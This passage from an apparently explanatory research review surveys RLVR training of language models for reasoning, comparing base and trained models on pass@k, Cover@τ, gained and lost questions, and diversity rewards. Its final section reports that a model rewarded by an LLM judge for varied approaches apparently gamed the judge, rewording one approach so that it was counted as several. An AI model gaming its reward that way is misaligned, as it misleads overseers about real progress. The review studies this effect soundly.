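Under the same rule, the hardest problems have no influence on training. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the problems the model most needs to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1−p)^G − p^G. With eight attempts, that is over 99% when p is 50% and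 about 8% when p is 1%.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RLVR-trained versions released by other teams. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Both versions of each model received the same prompt and were sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They drew up to 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, and up to 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions.

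The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew, usually when it was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, began nearly 30% ahead of their base models but still fell behind. Base models also overtook trained models in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

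On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base version of a related model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base version had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it during training. The unseen problems in the table come from the same collection as the training problems.

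| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, unseen problems | pass@256, unseen problems | pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The losses in pass@256 are much smaller than the gains in pass@1, and most of the loss on unseen problems comes after step 150. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the unseen problems. Narrowing therefore looks more like a result of continued training than an immediate effect of RLVR.

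Reduced randomness explains only part of the gap between the trained and base models. Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their token choices were about as random as the base models', but the trained models still trailed at large k.

The paper's stronger conclusion is that every reasoning path the trained models use already exists in the base model. Every text has some probability under a language model, so the conclusion depends on whether the base model would write those solutions in a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for text that a model would readily write. The trained model's solutions had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own most typical solutions.

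That test used only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a single unlikely token that the solution depends on. In a 1,000-token solution, a token with a probability of 1 in 50,000 raises the perplexity by only about 1%.

A more direct test is to sample the original model repeatedly on problems it appeared to solve only after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding before RLVR and right afterwards. With 64 samples per problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate per attempt was about 24%. It could therefore already produce these solutions fairly often, but greedy decoding missed them. The paper also found that short training mostly taught models to format their answers properly. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%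 under lenient marking, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning.

### Questions gained and questions lost

If a model starts solving ten questions and stops solving ten others, its pass@k doesn't change. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions by whether the model solved them at least once before training, after training, both or neither. Models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and between 1,024 and 16,384 at each of the others, except OLMo-2, which made 256.

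| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The ProRL models are an important case because their developers designed the method for unusually long training. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 9 questions in mathematics, less than 1% of the mathematics questions it solved, and 39 in other subjects. A run of 4,096 failures puts the chance of success per attempt below about 0.07% at 95% confidence, so the starting model effectively lacked at least some of these solutions.

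Chance accounts for some of the gains and losses. If a model has a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a question on each attempt, both before and after training, there is a 23% chance that it solves the question only in the 4,096 attempts after training, and an equal chance that it does so only in the 4,096 before. Chance alone can't produce 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could easily produce Phi-4's 23 losses against 16 gains.

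The effects also varied between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% of the questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

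Wu and colleagues then compared RLVR with supervised training on worked solutions, using the same starting model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and the same data. On Minerva, RLVR scored higher with one attempt, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised training reached 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and RLVR 55.2%. Supervised training matched or raised the starting model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while RLVR lowered it on four.

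Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast with distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the base model at every k. Outside solutions can supply approaches that a model would rarely try by itself.

### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, question whether the crossing measures reasoning at all. They tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem. Random guessing among the 30 values would give a pass@128 of about 99%.

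Guessing can favour the base model because its wrong answers are more varied, and a model that keeps returning the same wrong answer makes fewer lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of final answers, which is high when a model's attempts give many different answers. It fell from 1.30 to 0.66 after ProRL's training, while average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. But the entropy of individual token choices rose over the same training, so the wording became less predictable.

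As a remedy, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p ≥ τ) / (number of problems).

Suppose model A succeeds half the time on every problem, while model B always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, A scores 99.9% and B still scores 50%, which makes A look far better. B covers half the problems at both τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, while A covers all of them at 0.2 and none at 0.8. Guessing at random among 30 answers succeeds about 3% of the time, so it covers no problems at either threshold.

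The two measures are closely related. Dragoi and colleagues prove that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1−τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ,

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. As k grows, the weight moves towards zero. At k = 256, about 92% of it falls on thresholds below 1%.

The choice of measure changes how training methods rank. When models trained on algebra were tested on integration, GRPO had the highest pass@1 (59.7%) and Cover@0.2 (66.0%). At τ = 0.8, however, it covered 48.7% of the problems, fewer than PPO, an older algorithm (55.7%), and KL-Cov, a method meant to preserve randomness during training (56.3%). On a second group of tasks, the starting model covered 14.9% of problems at τ = 0.2 and only 1.1% at τ = 0.8, while GRPO covered 22.7% and 12.0%.

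Cover@τ limits the effect of guessing by ignoring correct answers that a model produces only rarely, including real solutions. A model that finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts gets no credit at τ = 0.2, yet the dispute is about such rare solutions. At very small thresholds, Cover@τ counts lucky guesses just as pass@k does. It measures reliability well but can't show whether a model has lost rare solutions.

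Checking the reasoning is a better test of whether correct answers were guesses. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts on GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after leaving out one unclear case for the base model. When they removed AIME problems that a model could guess, the pass@k curves followed a similar pattern. Guessing is even less likely to explain why the curves cross on programming problems.

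### Training that keeps or widens the range

If narrowing comes from continued training on problems a model already solves, choosing different problems should reduce it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using eight attempts per training problem. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate p of 12.5%, which already gives it a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can improve pass@1 but can barely improve pass@256.

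Late training barely improved even pass@1. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model solved some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before. The base model would also have solved some of its failed problems in a second batch of 256 attempts, so these gains alone are weak evidence that training enabled the model to solve new problems.

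Their experiment on which problems to train on is stronger. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could lower it. Under the GRPO rule, a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on training, so this experiment needed a version that penalises those attempts too, so that the model could learn from them.

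The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives more weight to problems the model solves less often. In the main experiments, a problem the model never solved in eight attempts got about three times the weight of one it solved once. The table compares the method with REINFORCE, a basic form of RLVR, after the same amount of training.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Gating, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | Gating, pass@256 |
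|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the three larger benchmarks, gating kept the base model's range but did not extend it. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. But the results show that RLVR can make a model much more accurate without narrowing its range, so the losses in other studies come from particular training recipes. Stopping training early recovered part of the loss without any new method.

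*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes scaling RLVR to a trillion parameters, reports a pattern that fits this account. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Wu and colleagues saw a less favourable pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose briefly above the starting level and then fell below it, and on OlympiadBench it dropped from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability.

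Cai and colleagues reported a larger increase in the range of problems a model could solve, using help from a stronger model. They gave the smaller model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. The stronger model then wrote solutions to a few problems that the smaller model could barely solve or that were just out of its reach. The smaller model trained on those solutions, then trained with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The team repeated this cycle three times.

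Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. In total, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models left 350. The trained models solved 226 of the 538, which implies that they failed on 38 problems the base models had solved. The exact counts are uncertain because they don't match the benchmark scores for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

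These gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Each cycle used only 20 to 43 teacher solutions, but Cai and colleagues didn't test their effect without the reinforcement learning that followed. In the earlier comparisons, supervised training widened the range by itself. Ordinary RLVR also did better in their experiments than the average suggests. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 24.4 points, and beat the curriculum on two of them. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on all three, by up to 18.2 points. Because the results differ so much between the models, it is hard to draw a general conclusion about RLVR from them.

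### Fewer approaches and more solved problems

These studies count solved problems, which doesn't show whether a model's solutions have become more repetitive. Lee and colleagues measured both. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems for 100 steps of GRPO. Its cov@16, the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions, fell from 2.30 to 1.79. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 27.8% and its pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version changed in the same directions.

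A model can therefore use fewer approaches and solve more problems. The two figures are easier to reconcile because they come from different problems. Coverage comes from 150 MATH problems that the smaller model already solved fairly often, where a model can drop its rarer approaches without failing. Pass@32 comes from harder problems, where carrying out a familiar approach more accurately can outweigh losing an unusual one. A k of 32 is also too small to rule out the pass@k curves crossing at a larger k.

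With 200 steps instead of 100, coverage fell further to 1.45. Pass@1 rose to 31.4%, while pass@32 fell to 63.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the lost approaches would have solved the problems the trained model missed. Their results show that RLVR increases repetition, but not that the repetition causes failures.

### Rewarding diversity

One possible remedy is to reward variety during training, and Lee and colleagues tested two published methods that do this. DQO rewards a group of attempts when their embedding vectors are spread out. DIVER gives each correct attempt a bonus for differing from the others in the group in wording or equations. The table shows averages over three training runs of Qwen2.5-3B.

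| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 28.4% | 65.1% | 1.71 |
| DQO | 25.8% | 63.0% | 1.69 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.8% | 66.5% | 1.61 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 65.2% | 1.75 |

No method preserved the base model's coverage, and the differences from plain GRPO were within the variation between runs. DIVER did maintain the scores it rewarded. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the rise in the wording score came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. The equation score rose for the same reason.

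Lee and colleagues then tried directly rewarding the use of different approaches. An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct attempts by approach, and each attempt earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the size of its group. If the judge puts eight correct attempts in one group, their bonuses add up to about 2.8, and if it splits them into two groups of four, the bonuses add up to 4. The model can earn the extra reward by using a second approach or by writing the first one in a way that the judge misclassifies as a second.

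To tell these apart, they also scored the model with GPT-5.2, which they had checked against human labels and had not used in training. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than the Qwen judge before training (2.30 against 2.03) but fewer afterwards (1.43 against 1.66). Coverage therefore fell by 38% when scored by GPT-5.2 and by 18% when scored by the Qwen judge, which had set the reward. The 1.43 was also below the 1.79 that GRPO reached with no diversity reward.

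Two other formulas for the bonus gave similar results, with independent scores of 1.49 and 1.50. Lee and colleagues tried only one size of model and one judge in training, and a stronger judge or a panel of different judges might be harder to satisfy without real variety. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since pass@32 with the 1/√n bonus was 65.0%, slightly higher than with GRPO alone.
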